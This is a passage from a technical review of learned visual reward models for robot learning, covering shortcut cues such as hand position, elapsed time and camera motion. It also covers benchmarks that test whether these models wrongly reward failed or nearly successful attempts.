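VIP is one general network for all tasks, whereas the motion reward needs a new model for each task, trained for 12 to 48 hours on two graphics cards, and someone has to name the relevant objects. The motion reward also excludes the arm, trains on video of the task itself, and predicts one step ahead instead of estimating the time to the goal, so its advantage over VIP could come from any of these differences.

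Verghese and Atkeson note that the missed handle may be partly due to the change from human to robot video rather than to a shortcut. That change may also partly explain the cloth run, although a purely random error is less likely there because the gripper's resting place matched the goal image.

They were also comparing VIP with their own method, which they had adjusted after watching the robot exploit it. They tested both rewards with the same learning algorithm, starting policies and number of attempts, so the results do show that VIP was the worse choice for this set-up, but not how a version of VIP adapted to each task would have done.

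### VIP in its authors' own robot experiments

Ma and colleagues had much better results with VIP on a real robot, on tasks that included folding a towel. They used the reward in a different way. The robot did not practise at all. Instead, a policy learned to imitate about 20 recorded attempts per task, and VIP determined how much each recorded movement counted:

weight = exp(τ · R)

R is VIP's reward for the step, and τ sets how strongly the reward affects the weight. With τ at 0.1, the value used for most of the tasks, a step with a reward of 2 gets a weight of 1.22, and one with a reward of −1 gets 0.90.

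The comparison policies gave every movement equal weight. Both kinds of policy used VIP's embedding as their visual input, so the difference between them comes from the reward.

| Task | Equal weights | Weighted by VIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close drawer | 50% | 100% |
| Push bottle | 50% | 90% |
| Place toy melon on plate | 10% | 60% |
| Fold towel | 20% | 90% |

Each percentage comes from only 10 attempts, but the improvement appears in all four tasks and is largest for the towel. VIP's reward evidently helped show which recorded movements mattered. When Ma and colleagues used R3M distances for the weights instead, the robot closed the drawer in 80% of attempts but never placed the melon or folded the towel.

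When the VIP-weighted policy failed to place the melon, the gripper had at least grasped it. Policies from the other methods often pushed the melon against the outer edge of the plate. In the drawer and towel tasks, the VIP-weighted policy sometimes missed at first, tried again and succeeded. The runs with R3M showed no such recoveries.

These observations suggest that VIP's reward has some use for contact with objects. They are less informative about shortcuts, because a reward for hand position would encourage much of the same movement as a reward for grasping when the robot reaches for the melon and grips it. VIP computed no rewards during the tests, so the second attempts are evidence about the policy. A good reward during training may have helped produce them, but they don't show that VIP would have scored the first, failed attempt correctly.

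The difference between 90% for the towel and 8.3% for the cloth may come from how the two policies were trained. In the towel experiment, the policy could only copy movements from recordings that people had made, and those recordings contained the grasp. VIP might have given high scores to an empty gripper above the far edge, but the robot had no chance to try that and be rewarded for it. In the cloth experiment, the robot chose its own movements and received VIP's reward for the result, so it could learn to repeat movements that VIP wrongly scored highly. This explanation remains untested because the cloths, cameras and algorithms also differed.

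Ma and colleagues compared VIP's scores with hand-written rewards in the simulated kitchen and found places where the two did not match and where a robot could get stuck. R3M had this problem more severely.

### Similar mistakes by a model trained on robot data

False positives also occur in models with a very different training history. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) examines Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind vision-language model trained partly on robotics data and designed to reason about physical scenes and estimate progress. Its errors are therefore not evidence about rewards learned only from human video.

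Lee's team gave the model an instruction and a video of a whole attempt, and asked it for a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Each attempt gets only one score, so there is no reward curve. The team presents three errors.

- **An unopened drawer.** The instruction was to pull the drawer out. The gripper failed to take hold of the handle and slipped to the right, and the drawer stayed shut. The score was 5.
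- **An opened drawer.** The robot carried out the same instruction successfully. The score was 2.
- **A toy above a towel.** The robot had to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel. The video ended with the monkey held above the towel, and the score was 5.

The toy is a weaker example than the closed drawer. Lee and colleagues say in the caption that the toy is obviously hovering, but elsewhere they call the last frame ambiguous.

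Lee and colleagues then prompted the model to describe each video in detail. For the closed drawer, it correctly listed the box, the handle and the objects behind them, but added that the gripper closed around the handle and pulled. The description of the monkey likewise ended with the robot lowering it onto the towel. For the drawer that did open, the description stopped with the gripper in front of the handle, apparently ready to grasp it. They suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial visual evidence and misses changes late in a video.

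The descriptions fit the scores well, but they came from a separate prompt, so they may not reflect how the model arrived at its scores. A model that merely rewarded a hand near the handle should have given both drawer videos a high score, yet the success scored low. If the model missed the end of the video, that would explain the low score for the success, but not the high score for the failure. These examples were selected as illustrations, and they can't show how common each error is or which visible feature caused it.

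### Objects in view in Minecraft

The clearest cases involving object visibility come from Minecraft, a video game in which the player explores a world of blocks and animals from a first-person view. *MineDojo* (2022), a framework for training agents in the game, came with a large collection of YouTube videos and with MineCLIP, a model that learned to match video clips to their narration. In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023), Jiang, Yue and colleagues examined MineCLIP as a reward and built a modified version, CLIP4MC.

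MineCLIP looks at the last 16 frames and estimates the probability P that they match the task's sentence and not one of the other sentences in a list. With N sentences in total, the reward is

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

so a clip earns something only if it matches the task better than a random guess would. Jiang and colleagues found that this reward was similarly high whenever the target was in the picture. An agent told to hunt a cow therefore got little guidance about whether to approach the cow or just look at it. The effect was not absolute. Over 5,000 steps of cow hunting, MineCLIP's reward had a correlation of 0.62 with the cow's size in the picture, so a closer cow did tend to earn more.

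The agent never completed the chicken-hunting task in any of the four training runs. It tended to keep looking at the sky, and Jiang and colleagues infer that this view earned a high reward. There was no chicken in the sky, so object visibility can't explain the reward. The researchers blame the training data, in which narrators often talk about something that isn't on screen. When they trained the same kind of model on clips selected for a better match between words and pictures, agents succeeded in 15.3% of chicken hunts.

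CLIP4MC goes further and ties the reward to the target's size. If the target takes up only a small part of a training clip, the training procedure sometimes treats the clip as a mismatch. This happens more often for smaller targets, up to half the time. The model thus learns to give distant animals lower scores. The correlation between reward and size rose to 0.81, and success improved in all four hunting tasks:

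| Task | MineCLIP | Same design, cleaner clips | CLIP4MC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunt a cow | 11.6% | 17.3% | 39.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5% | 33.0% | 45.9% |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5% | 14.1% | 30.6% |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0% | 15.3% | 26.1% |

On easier tasks, such as milking a cow, the three models performed about equally well. In the hunting tasks, the animals run away when attacked, so the agent has to keep chasing them, and a reward for getting closer is more useful.

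Jiang and colleagues use the target's size on screen as a stand-in for task completion, but size is also an appearance cue. An unharmed cow can fill the screen, and after a successful hunt there is no cow left to measure. CLIP4MC replaced a weak cue with one that helps the agent approach its target. The game could also detect a completed hunt and give a true reward for it, which limits the harm from an imperfect cue.

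The robot experiments by Ma and colleagues, by Verghese and Atkeson, and by Lee and colleagues include no comparable case of a reward rising because an object came into view or the camera moved. The first two teams used fixed cameras for their reward images, whereas a Minecraft agent can turn its view at any moment, like a robot with a camera on its head or wrist.

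## Experiments that change one visual cue at a time

A failed run can show that a reward went wrong, but it rarely shows which visual cue was responsible, because the hand's position, the camera view and the elapsed time usually change together. Controlled experiments can separate these cues in two ways. The first is to take a recording, such as one of a drawer being opened, edit a single feature like the wall colour, and compare the model's scores before and after. The drawer is open equally far in both versions, so any difference in score comes from the edit. A tester can also re-render the whole scene, or keep the video and change the instruction. The second way is to remove a cue, retrain the model without it, and measure the remaining accuracy. This shows how useful the cue was in that data, although the retrained model may rely on another cue instead.

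*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026), which describes a reward model for robot manipulation, sets rules for image edits that keep the original's progress value. An edit may alter a small part of the background, add or remove a few objects, recolour one or two objects that don't matter for the task, or partly hide the target or the gripper. The robot, the target and the contact between them must stay unchanged. New objects can't be placed next to the gripper or the target, so these edits don't test whether a look-alike beside the target would confuse the model.

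A score that stays the same under such edits is not enough evidence on its own, because a model that counted frames and ignored the images would also pass. *RARM* (2026) describes a small test of a progress model for robots. The test adds glare, a green tint, a black box or a perspective warp to the frames of one successful attempt. In all four cases, the estimated progress stayed close to the straight line that counting frames would produce. A score can also be stable because it contains little information. In the noise tests of *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026), scores from CLIP changed little when random noise covered the frames, but they were consistently weak on clean frames too.

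A complete test also needs the reverse comparison, which keeps the visual cue fixed and changes the task state. For example, two images could show the hand in the same place but the drawer open in only one. A good reward should score the two images differently.

### The hand

Chang, Prakash and Gupta (2023) removed the hand from kitchen videos and measured the effect on a learned reward in *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos*. They used EPIC-KITCHENS clips of people opening drawers (348 clips), cupboards (419) and fridges (261), and trained a network to predict progress labels from single images.

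They trained it on three versions of the images. The first was the raw frames. For the second, software outlined the hand and a generative model painted over it (inpainting), filling the gap with what the three previous frames had shown behind the hand, or with a plausible guess. The third was the inpainted image plus a green dot where the top of the hand had been.

The test videos, filmed with a head-mounted camera, showed a reacher-grabber, which is a hand-held tool with a gripper at the end. Ten recordings were of drawers, 10 of cupboards and 5 of fridges. Chang and colleagues removed the gripper or replaced it with a dot in the same way, and then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the order of the predicted scores with the order of the frames. The correlation is 1 if the scores rise in exactly the order of the frames and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

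| Images | Drawer | Cupboard | Fridge | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw frames | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.660 | 0.558 |
| Hand removed | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.671 | 0.605 |
| Hand replaced by a dot | 0.585 | 0.582 | 0.676 | 0.614 |

Removing the hand raised the overall correlation by 0.047, and adding the dot raised it by another 0.009. The second gain is very small for a sample of only 25 recordings, and the published table gives no spread, but the gain appears in all three tasks.

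In the five-frame drawer example, deleting the hand also deletes useful information. The drawer is shut in the first three frames, so without the hand those frames are identical, and a model that scores single images must give them the same score. A perfect measure of the drawer's opening would have a rank correlation of 0.89 with the order of the frames, while the hand's position would have a correlation of 1. A robot that has not yet reached the handle needs some of the information in the hand's position, which the dot preserves without the hand's appearance.

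For the same reason, this test favours a score that follows the hand. If the robot missed the handle and completed the motion anyway, the hand's position would still correlate perfectly with time. The test used only the order of the frames as its true values, and the recordings were demonstrations of the task, so the correlations can't show whether any of the three rewards gives false positives.

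Inpainting also removes both the hand's position as a cue and the difference in appearance between a human hand and a metal gripper. Chang and colleagues attribute the weaker results with raw frames to that difference. Their explanation fits the numbers, since the correlation did not fall when the dot restored the hand's position. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rewards trained on human hands transfer poorly to grippers than that they rely on hand position as a shortcut.

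A follow-up experiment on a real robot included failed attempts. The robot stood at a fixed distance from a drawer and chose only how far to extend its arm before closing the gripper and pulling back. The drawer opened only if the robot had grasped the handle. The reward was the sum of two scores, one at the attempted grasp and one after the arm had retracted. After each round of 20 attempts, the robot drew its next distances from a distribution fitted to the seven with the highest reward.

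Training with the dot version led to a higher success rate than training with either of the other versions. This result is more informative than the rank correlations, because the gripper ends up back near the robot whether or not it pulled the drawer with it. A score based only on the gripper's position should hardly differ between the two outcomes at that point. But the score at the attempted grasp also counted, and the robot had only one number to learn, so the result may not extend to a robot that controls its whole movement.

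### Elapsed time

de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues (2023), in *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?*, asked how much of a progress estimate could come from the clock alone. They trained five networks on progress labels, three from earlier papers on progress prediction and two standard image networks, one of them with a memory of earlier frames. They used three collections of real video:

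- UCF101-24, short clips of 24 activities such as cliff diving and walking the dog
- Breakfast, in which 52 people make coffee, pancakes and other things in 18 kitchens
- Cholec80, 80 recordings of gallbladder operations through an endoscope

They compared the networks with three rules that ignore the picture. One always predicts 50%, which is wrong by 25 percentage points on average when the labels run evenly from 0 to 100%. Another predicts a random number and is wrong by about 33 points. The third counts frames. For frame i, it predicts the average progress that the training videos had reached at frame i:

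p̂ᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) Σ pᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾

Here pᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the progress label of frame i in training video m, and Nᵢ is the number of training videos that last at least i frames. If three training videos have 50, 100 and 200 frames, their labels at frame 40 are 80%, 40% and 20%, and the rule predicts 47%. At frame 80 the shortest video has ended, so the rule predicts 60%, the average of the other two labels.

De Boer and colleagues also trained the networks with every frame replaced by random noise. A network with a memory can still count noisy frames, but they contain no useful visual information. If the original frames help, the network should do better with them than with noise.

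Real video frames mostly did not help the networks on UCF101-24 and Breakfast. The two networks without a memory did about as well as the rule that always predicts 50%. Two of the three networks with a memory did no better than this rule on UCF101-24 and worse than it on Breakfast. When those two networks received noise instead of real frames, their errors fell to roughly the level of the frame counter. ProgressNet, an older network designed for this purpose, did better with real frames than with noise on UCF101-24, however.

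De Boer and colleagues conclude that the networks had overfitted, learning details of the training videos that did not carry over to new ones. If the networks had only been counting frames, they would have done equally well with real frames. For learned rewards, the more useful finding is how well the frame counter did, because a progress estimate that rises in the right order may contain no more information about the task than a count of frames.

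In de Boer's second round of training, the networks saw segments with random starting points and speeds. This made counting useless, because the tenth frame could come from any part of the activity. All five networks then fell to the level of a constant 50% guess on UCF101-24, so preventing counting did not make them learn the activity instead. As a similar safeguard against counting, ReWiND marks the position of only the first frame.

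The operations were a partial exception. On complete recordings from Cholec80, all five networks did better with real frames than with noise, and two slightly beat the frame counter. Their estimates changed when the first surgical tool appeared, and again when the collection bag came into view near the end. In these recordings the bag is a reliable sign that the operation is nearly over, but it is still an appearance cue, and an estimate that jumps when the bag appears would presumably also jump if a surgeon brought it out too early.

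To check that the networks could learn from pictures, de Boer and colleagues generated 1,000 tiny videos of a progress bar filling from left to right. The videos had between 19 and 145 frames, and each bar filled at its own slightly irregular speed. Counting frames gave an average error of 12.9 points on these videos. All five networks did better, which showed that they could learn visual progress when the picture displayed it clearly and consistently.

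This evidence about rewards is indirect. None of the networks was used to train a robot, all the labels came from elapsed time, and every video showed a complete activity, so the tests included no failed attempts to misjudge. The networks also used image and video models from the 2010s, and the much larger vision-language models behind many rewards of 2025 and 2026 may extract more from a frame. The frame counter is still a useful check on these newer rewards, because it takes almost no compute and any measure of progress ought to beat it.

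### Camera motion

Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018) made the best-known measurement of camera motion as a shortcut in *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*. They trained a network to tell whether a video was running forwards or backwards. Its input was optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next but not its colours or textures. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

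On UCF101, a popular collection of human action videos, the network was right 98% of the time. Some of that accuracy came from black borders rather than the actions. About 46% of the videos had these borders, and compression had left faint patterns in them that changed differently depending on whether the video played forward or backward. When Wei and colleagues made the borders pure black and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 90%.

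Wei and colleagues then sorted the 1,000 test clips with the most confident answers into 20 groups, using the features the network had computed. In some groups the camera consistently tilted down, and in others it zoomed in. People filming tend to make these movements in one direction, so a network can tell whether a clip is playing forwards or backwards without using the action. To measure the effect, Wei and colleagues selected videos that software could stabilise well. Accuracy on these videos fell from 88% to 75% after stabilisation, so camera motion accounted for about a third of the network's advantage over guessing.

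Video compression was a suspected shortcut that turned out not to matter. Common video formats store many frames as changes from earlier ones, which might have revealed the direction of time. Wei and colleagues collected videos without this kind of compression, then compressed copies of them in both directions. Accuracy stayed between 58% and 59% whichever version they used for training and testing. The network also performed well without the borders and the camera motion, reaching 81% and 79% on two larger collections cleaned of both. This was close to the 81% and 83% that people achieved on samples of those collections.

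The network was not a reward model, so this is again indirect evidence about rewards. It is relevant because VIP and LIV also learn from the order of frames, and any feature that changes in a regular direction helps with that. However, the camera movements in UCF101 come from people choosing how to film something, whereas those in Ego4D come from people turning their heads as they work.

*Seeing without Pixels* (2025) comes closer to that second kind of footage. It describes CamFormer, a network whose only input is the camera's path. For first-person video, the path was enough to predict much of what the wearer was doing. CamFormer did well on physical activities but less well on procedural ones, in which the camera moves more subtly. Most household tasks in robot research, such as opening a drawer or putting a lid on a jar, are procedural. A reward model trained on head-mounted video could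 therefore use camera motion as a cue, though probably a weaker one than sport would provide. The CamFormer results don't show whether VIP or LIV uses this cue.

*MARVL* (2026), which describes a way to use vision-language models as rewards, includes a more direct test. It follows one ideal robot trajectory and switches to a random camera every five steps. The raw reward fluctuated drastically with the viewpoint, although the robot was making steady progress. After the model's image encoder was fine-tuned, the reward curve stayed consistent. Head and wrist cameras move smoothly rather than jumping between viewpoints as in the test, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

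A model's reward should also depend partly on the camera view. If the new view hides the drawer, the image gives less evidence that the drawer is open. Liang and colleagues found that most of the models they tested scored the same successful attempt lower when the camera view did not show the decisive step.

### Bodies, objects and backgrounds

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) changed the agent's body. Its reward is based on distance to the goal in an embedding trained to align videos of the same task. Training picks a frame in one video, finds its closest match in a second video, and then finds the closest match to that frame in the first video. The loss is small if this search returns to the starting frame. A small loss requires features that occur in both videos in the same order, regardless of the agent's appearance or speed. The goal is the average embedding of the last frames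 of the demonstrations, which were all successful.

The test task was a two-dimensional simulation of sweeping, in which an agent pushes three objects into a marked zone. Zakka and colleagues built four agents: three sticks of different lengths and a round gripper with two fingers. They collected 1,000 demonstrations from each. The longest stick can sweep all three objects at once and finishes more than twice as fast as the gripper. In each experiment, they learned a reward from three agents' demonstrations and used it to train the fourth agent. The policy received exact positions instead of images, so only the reward depended on what the agent looked like.

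The new agents learned faster with XIRL than with the other learned rewards compared. A reward that only recognised the training agents should have failed here. But the objects, colours and background were the same as in training.

In *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) also changed the objects. In their version of the sweeping task, each block has one of four colours, one of six shapes, a random orientation, and a size between 75% and 125% of the original, while the background stays the same. They compared XIRL with their own method, GraphIRL, which uses the same alignment training but replaces each image with a list of boxes around the objects and the distances between them. GraphIRL's reward therefore receives no information about colour, texture or background.

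GraphIRL did much better than XIRL when both rewards were learned from the original blocks and then used to train a new agent on the varied ones. The gripper succeeded in 58% of attempts with GraphIRL and 35% with XIRL, and the long stick succeeded in 99% and 56%. This test changed both the agent and the blocks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the blocks by itself. But when Kumar and colleagues changed only the agent, the two methods performed about equally well, so the gap probably comes from the appearance of the blocks.

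During reinforcement learning, GraphIRL's bounding boxes came from the simulator's exact object positions, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have. This gave it an advantage over XIRL, which had to work from images. The comparison shows that an image-based reward can fail when colours and shapes change, but not how well GraphIRL would do with the errors of a real object detector.

Kumar and colleagues also trained both rewards on videos of people, used them to train a simulated robot arm, and then ran the resulting policies on a real arm. The tasks were to reach a marked spot, push a cube to a goal, and put a peg into a box. Each real-robot result comes from 15 trials.

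| Task | XIRL | Hand-written reward | GraphIRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach, simulation | 47.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Push, simulation | 18.7% | 51.2% | 83.2% |
| Reach, real robot | 26% | 93% | 86% |
| Push, real robot | 27% | 47% | 60% |
| Peg in box, real robot | 6% | 60% | 53% |

Here the body, the objects and the surroundings all changed together, so the table can't show which change hurt XIRL. The plotted rewards show that XIRL and another image-based reward produced false negatives, giving low scores even to successful attempts. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the visual difference between the human videos and the simulator.

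In a failed push, however, the same two image-based rewards rose although the box had made no forward progress towards the goal, while GraphIRL's reward did not rise. The image-based rewards had learned from videos of people pushing successfully, so this is a false positive from rewards trained on human video, though it is only one plotted example. A similar plot for XIRL is more ambiguous. A robot arm collided with a drawer instead of opening it, and XIRL gave a partial reward. Zakka and colleagues, who published the plot, count this as proper credit for moving towards the drawer, which is reasonable up to the collision.

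XIRL and GraphIRL are small models trained for one task at a time. Newer work tries to ignore colour and background, as GraphIRL does, without giving the model a list of objects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, train their model, DiTaR, in two stages. First, an encoder learns to help a prediction network, which also receives the written instruction, predict the next stretch of video. Since the instruction already supplies the task, the encoder can store everything else, such as lighting and viewpoint. The researchers then freeze this encoder, remove the instruction from the prediction network, and train a second encoder to supply the missing task information. Another network learns to reconstruct the second encoder's output from a noisy copy of it, the preceding frames and the instruction. The reward is positive when the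 reconstruction becomes more accurate from one moment to the next.

Li and colleagues report that DiTaR's reward stays stable when irrelevant parts of the picture change. The separation may explain this, but so may the training data. DiTaR was trained mainly on large, varied collections of robot video, with a small share from the simulated test tasks, whereas the rewards it was compared with were trained only on expert videos of those tasks. A model trained on video from many different rooms is less likely to depend on the appearance of any one room. Training DiTaR and the other rewards on the same videos would separate the two explanations.

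## Benchmarks built from failed and nearly successful attempts

Visual reward models are commonly tested on whether they score later frames of a successful video higher. The standard measure is value-order correlation (VOC), the correlation between a model's values and the time order of the frames. To check what this test measures, Liang and colleagues applied it to a rule that ignores the picture and outputs the fraction of the video that has elapsed. The rule had a VOC of 1.000, higher than any model they evaluated.

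A model that tracks the task perfectly can have a lower VOC than this rule, because a robot may drop an object and pick it up again before succeeding. If the true progress in five frames is 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, a model that outputs exactly these values has a VOC of only 0.76. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids VOC because it can penalise a model for correctly lowering its estimate after a mistake.

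A benchmark made only of successful videos can't test whether a model gives low scores to finished attempts that deserve them, because it contains none. That test requires failures, especially hard negatives, which are failed or mismatched examples chosen to look like successes.

### How RRM-Bench-1K separates the task from its usual signs

Liang and colleagues built their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, from recordings on RoboChallenge, a platform where learned policies attempt standard tasks on real robots. They drew 1,500 candidates with a mix of zero, partial and full scores from 44,461 finished attempts, and annotators chose which to keep. The benchmark has 1,117 videos of 52 tasks on five kinds of robot. The failures happened while the policies were trying to do the tasks and were not staged.

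The published counts imply fewer than 220 separate attempts, far below 1,117, because up to three cameras filmed each attempt and some videos pair an attempt with a narrower instruction.

Annotators marked the moments when a robot completed a step, failed at one, dropped something or undid earlier work. A program then turned these marks into a score for the task state throughout the video. In one attempt to put books back on a shelf, the robot knocked the shelf over after 19.6 seconds, and the score fell to zero.

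Four sets of videos, or suites, each separate the task from something that usually accompanies it.

| Suite | What the paired examples share | What differs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action–effect | The motion | Whether the motion had its effect | Pressing a switch that doesn't flip |
| Semantic/ordered constraint | Grasping, carrying and releasing | Whether the object, place and order are right | Putting a product in the wrong basket |
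| Persistence/reversal | A completed step | Whether the step is still complete | Knocking over a shelf after filling it |
| Visibility | The task state | Whether the camera shows it | A wrist camera that faces the front of a drawer |

The 27 evaluators include 19 specialised models from 14 methods, but not VIP, LIV or R3M. Most of the specialised models learned from robot data, and the two methods listed as using human video combined it with robot recordings, so the results do not cover rewards learned from human video alone.

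| Method | What it learned from |
| --- | --- |
| Flora-Rewarder | Labels from people, recorded successes and a vision-language model |
| GVL | No reward training; it prompts Gemini 3.8 Flash with shuffled frames |
| Large Reward Models | Robot, human and simulated demonstrations with time labels |
| PRIMO-R1 | Video with labels for the steps of a task |
| ProcVLM | Demonstrations with synthetic labels |
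| Robo-Dopamine | Pairs of frames built around key frames that people marked; version 2.0 adds synthetic failures |
| Robo-ValueRL | Robot demonstrations and practice attempts |
| Robometer | Robot recordings, including failures |
| RoboReward | Robot recordings, with real and constructed failures |
| RynnValue | Video of physical tasks, labelled by timestamp |
| SOLE-R1 | Synthetic examples of reasoning about progress |
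| TOPReward | No reward training; it reads probabilities from Qwen3-VL-8B |
| VLAC | Robot and human video |
| VLAC-Cut | Robot video with failures and recoveries |

The other eight evaluators are general-purpose models that Liang and colleagues prompted without further training. Seven are vision-language models: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI; Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic; and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google. The eighth, Jev 1.14 from TypeSafe AI, outputs probabilities over a fixed list of answers.

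### Failed attempts with success-level scores

The action–effect and semantic suites contain 34 failed attempts. Liang and colleagues compared the final score of each failure with the scores of fully completed attempts at the same task. They counted a failure as a false positive if its score reached the median for the completed attempts.

| Model | Failed attempts with a success-level score |
| --- | --- |
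| Flora-Rewarder | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% |
| Robometer | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Jev 1.14 | 12% |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% |
| TOPReward | 56% |
| Robo-Dopamine-3B | 56% |
| Large Reward Models | 56% |
| VLAC-8B | 72% |

By definition, about half of all successes reach the median, so a model that couldn't distinguish failures from successes would have a false-positive rate of around 50%, which is VLAC-Cut's rate. Each failed attempt accounts for about three percentage points, so the order of the best models means little. But the gap between 12% and 50% is far too large to come from one or two videos.

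Training on failures does not guarantee a good result on this test. Robometer and VLAC-Cut both learned from recordings that included failures, but Robometer's rate was 9% and VLAC-Cut's was 50%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the reason Robometer did better is unclear from this comparison.

The best models did somewhat worse on a different set of 33 attempts, in which the robot completed no part of the task. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 15% of these a success-level score, Flora-Rewarder 18% and Robometer 21%. TOPReward, ProcVLM and Robo-Dopamine-3B each gave 58% of them such a score.

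In one attempt from the action–effect suite, a robot went through the motion of watering a plant without watering it, and the can later tipped over. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores nine models gave the attempt. After the failed watering, Claude Opus 5.5 and five others kept or raised their scores, and only GPT-6 Luna, SOLE-R1 and Robo-Dopamine 2.0 lowered theirs.

### Detecting lost progress

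A reward that guides a robot step by step also has to fall when the robot loses progress. Liang and colleagues sampled one frame per second and, wherever the task state changed between neighbouring frames, checked whether the model's score moved in the same direction. Of these 17,381 changes, 1,702 were losses of progress.

Precision is the share of the falls a model reports that are real. Recall is the share of real falls that the model reports. F1 combines the two:

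F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. RoboReward-4B had a VOC of 0.807 but an F1 of 0.072, with a precision of 0.209 and a recall of 0.044. A rule that reported a fall every time would have an F1 of about 0.18.

The table also gives Kendall's τ, which measures how well a model ranks finished attempts. It is the share of pairs of attempts at the same task that the model ranks correctly, minus the share it ranks incorrectly. Elapsed time gives every finished video the same score, so its τ is zero.

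| Score | VOC | Ranking of finished attempts, τ | F1 for falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| VLAC-8B | 0.414 | 0.120 | 0.169 |
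| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.182 |

The best F1 from a single camera was low, at 0.366 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Scores from RoboReward and Large Reward Models did not change for 73% of the changes in task state. Most other specialised models reported falls far too often, including when the robot was making progress. When given the whole video in one request, the general vision-language models rarely reported a fall and missed at least three quarters of the real ones.

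The test puts RoboReward at a disadvantage because the model gives a whole attempt one of five grades. To get a curve from it, Liang and colleagues had it grade 16 successively longer portions of each video. With only five grades, a small loss of progress often leaves the grade unchanged. The result is good evidence that a high VOC can hide insensitivity to setbacks, but weaker evidence of how well RoboReward grades whole attempts, the task it was built for.

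The labels also make the F1 scores hard to interpret. The labelling program gives temporary credit while a robot tries a step and withdraws it if the step fails. These withdrawals account for 863 of the 1,702 falls. A model that correctly gave no credit for the failed attempt would have none to withdraw, and the test would count that as a missed fall. The results for particular kinds of loss are more informative.

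### Why wrong placements are harder to detect than drops

The falls include 704 after the robot dropped something or failed to release it and 54 after it put something in the wrong place. Some models report falls so often that they will catch many of both kinds by chance, so Liang and colleagues compared a model's recall for each kind with how often it reported a fall anywhere in the videos.

For drops, every general vision-language model's recall was 10 to 36 percentage points above its overall rate. For wrong placements, none exceeded its overall rate by more than 4 points. The specialised models Robometer and VLAC-2B exceeded theirs by 19 points, but no specialised model caught more than half of the wrong placements.

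Someone who hasn't read the instruction can still recognize a drop as a setback, because the object leaves the gripper and lands where the robot didn't carry it. When the robot puts a product in the wrong basket, it grasps, carries and releases the product as it would in a success. To detect the error, the model has to identify the basket in the picture and compare it with the one in the instruction. It has to make a similar comparison for a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. These failures also belong to the semantic suite, but the 54 falls cover only wrong destinations.

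In one basket video, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full progress and GPT-6 Luna's also kept rising. The scores of several specialised models dipped when the robot let go, then rose again. Only VLAC-Cut's score ended near zero, although it had a high rate of false positives across the 34 failures.

A further test kept the video the same and changed the instruction. When a task has several parts, such as putting away more than one object, a narrower instruction may cover only the part that the robot has finished. A model that follows the instruction should then score the attempt higher under the narrow instruction than under the full one. The general vision-language models did so in 68% to 90% of 322 comparisons, compared with 29% to 38% for the Robo-Dopamine models, 39% for VLAC-Cut and 45% for SOLE-R1.

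The general models therefore use the instruction but still miss wrong placements, possibly because it's easier to work out how much of a task an instruction covers than to notice that one basket is the wrong one. The two tests also differ in that one compares scores at a single moment and the other checks whether the score falls between two moments.

### Results that the robot later undoes

Most models detected falls more often when the robot undid something it had already achieved. Robometer detected 55% of these falls and the larger Robo-Dopamine 2.0 model detected 68%, both well above their overall rates. RoboReward detected none and VLAC-Cut only 15%. However, the 66 falls come from seven attempts, so a single unusual video could change these percentages considerably.

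When the bookshelf fell over, the scores of five of the nine plotted models dropped to 0.05 or below. Flora-Rewarder's score stayed near 0.5, while PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended with higher scores than before the fall.

A model's score can also fall when it shouldn't. In one video, a robot failed three times to put a flower in a vase before two flowers stayed in, which completed half the task. The scores from VLAC-Cut and PRIMO-R1 rose through every failure. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose each time the robot carried a flower and fell back when the carrying ended, whether or not the flower stayed in the vase. Its final score was near zero, a false negative that fits the robot's motion better than the state of the vase.

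### Views that hide the decisive step

Annotators judged that 715 of the videos showed enough to assess the task, 374 showed only part of what was needed, and 28 showed too little. For 347 of the videos that did not show enough, the benchmark also includes a sufficient view of the same attempt. Because both videos show the same attempt, any difference between their scores must come from the camera view.

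Liang and colleagues measured accuracy here with Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls. Macro-F1 was lower on the reduced views for 24 of 26 models. The largest drop was 0.129, for both RynnValue-8B and GPT-6 Luna.

A poor view can cause false negatives as well as false positives. In one successful attempt, the robot put a bottle opener in a drawer. Using the front camera view, Claude Opus 5.5 and PRIMO-R1 both gave a final score of 1.00. Using the wrist camera view, which didn't show the placement, their final scores were 0.04 and 0.33.

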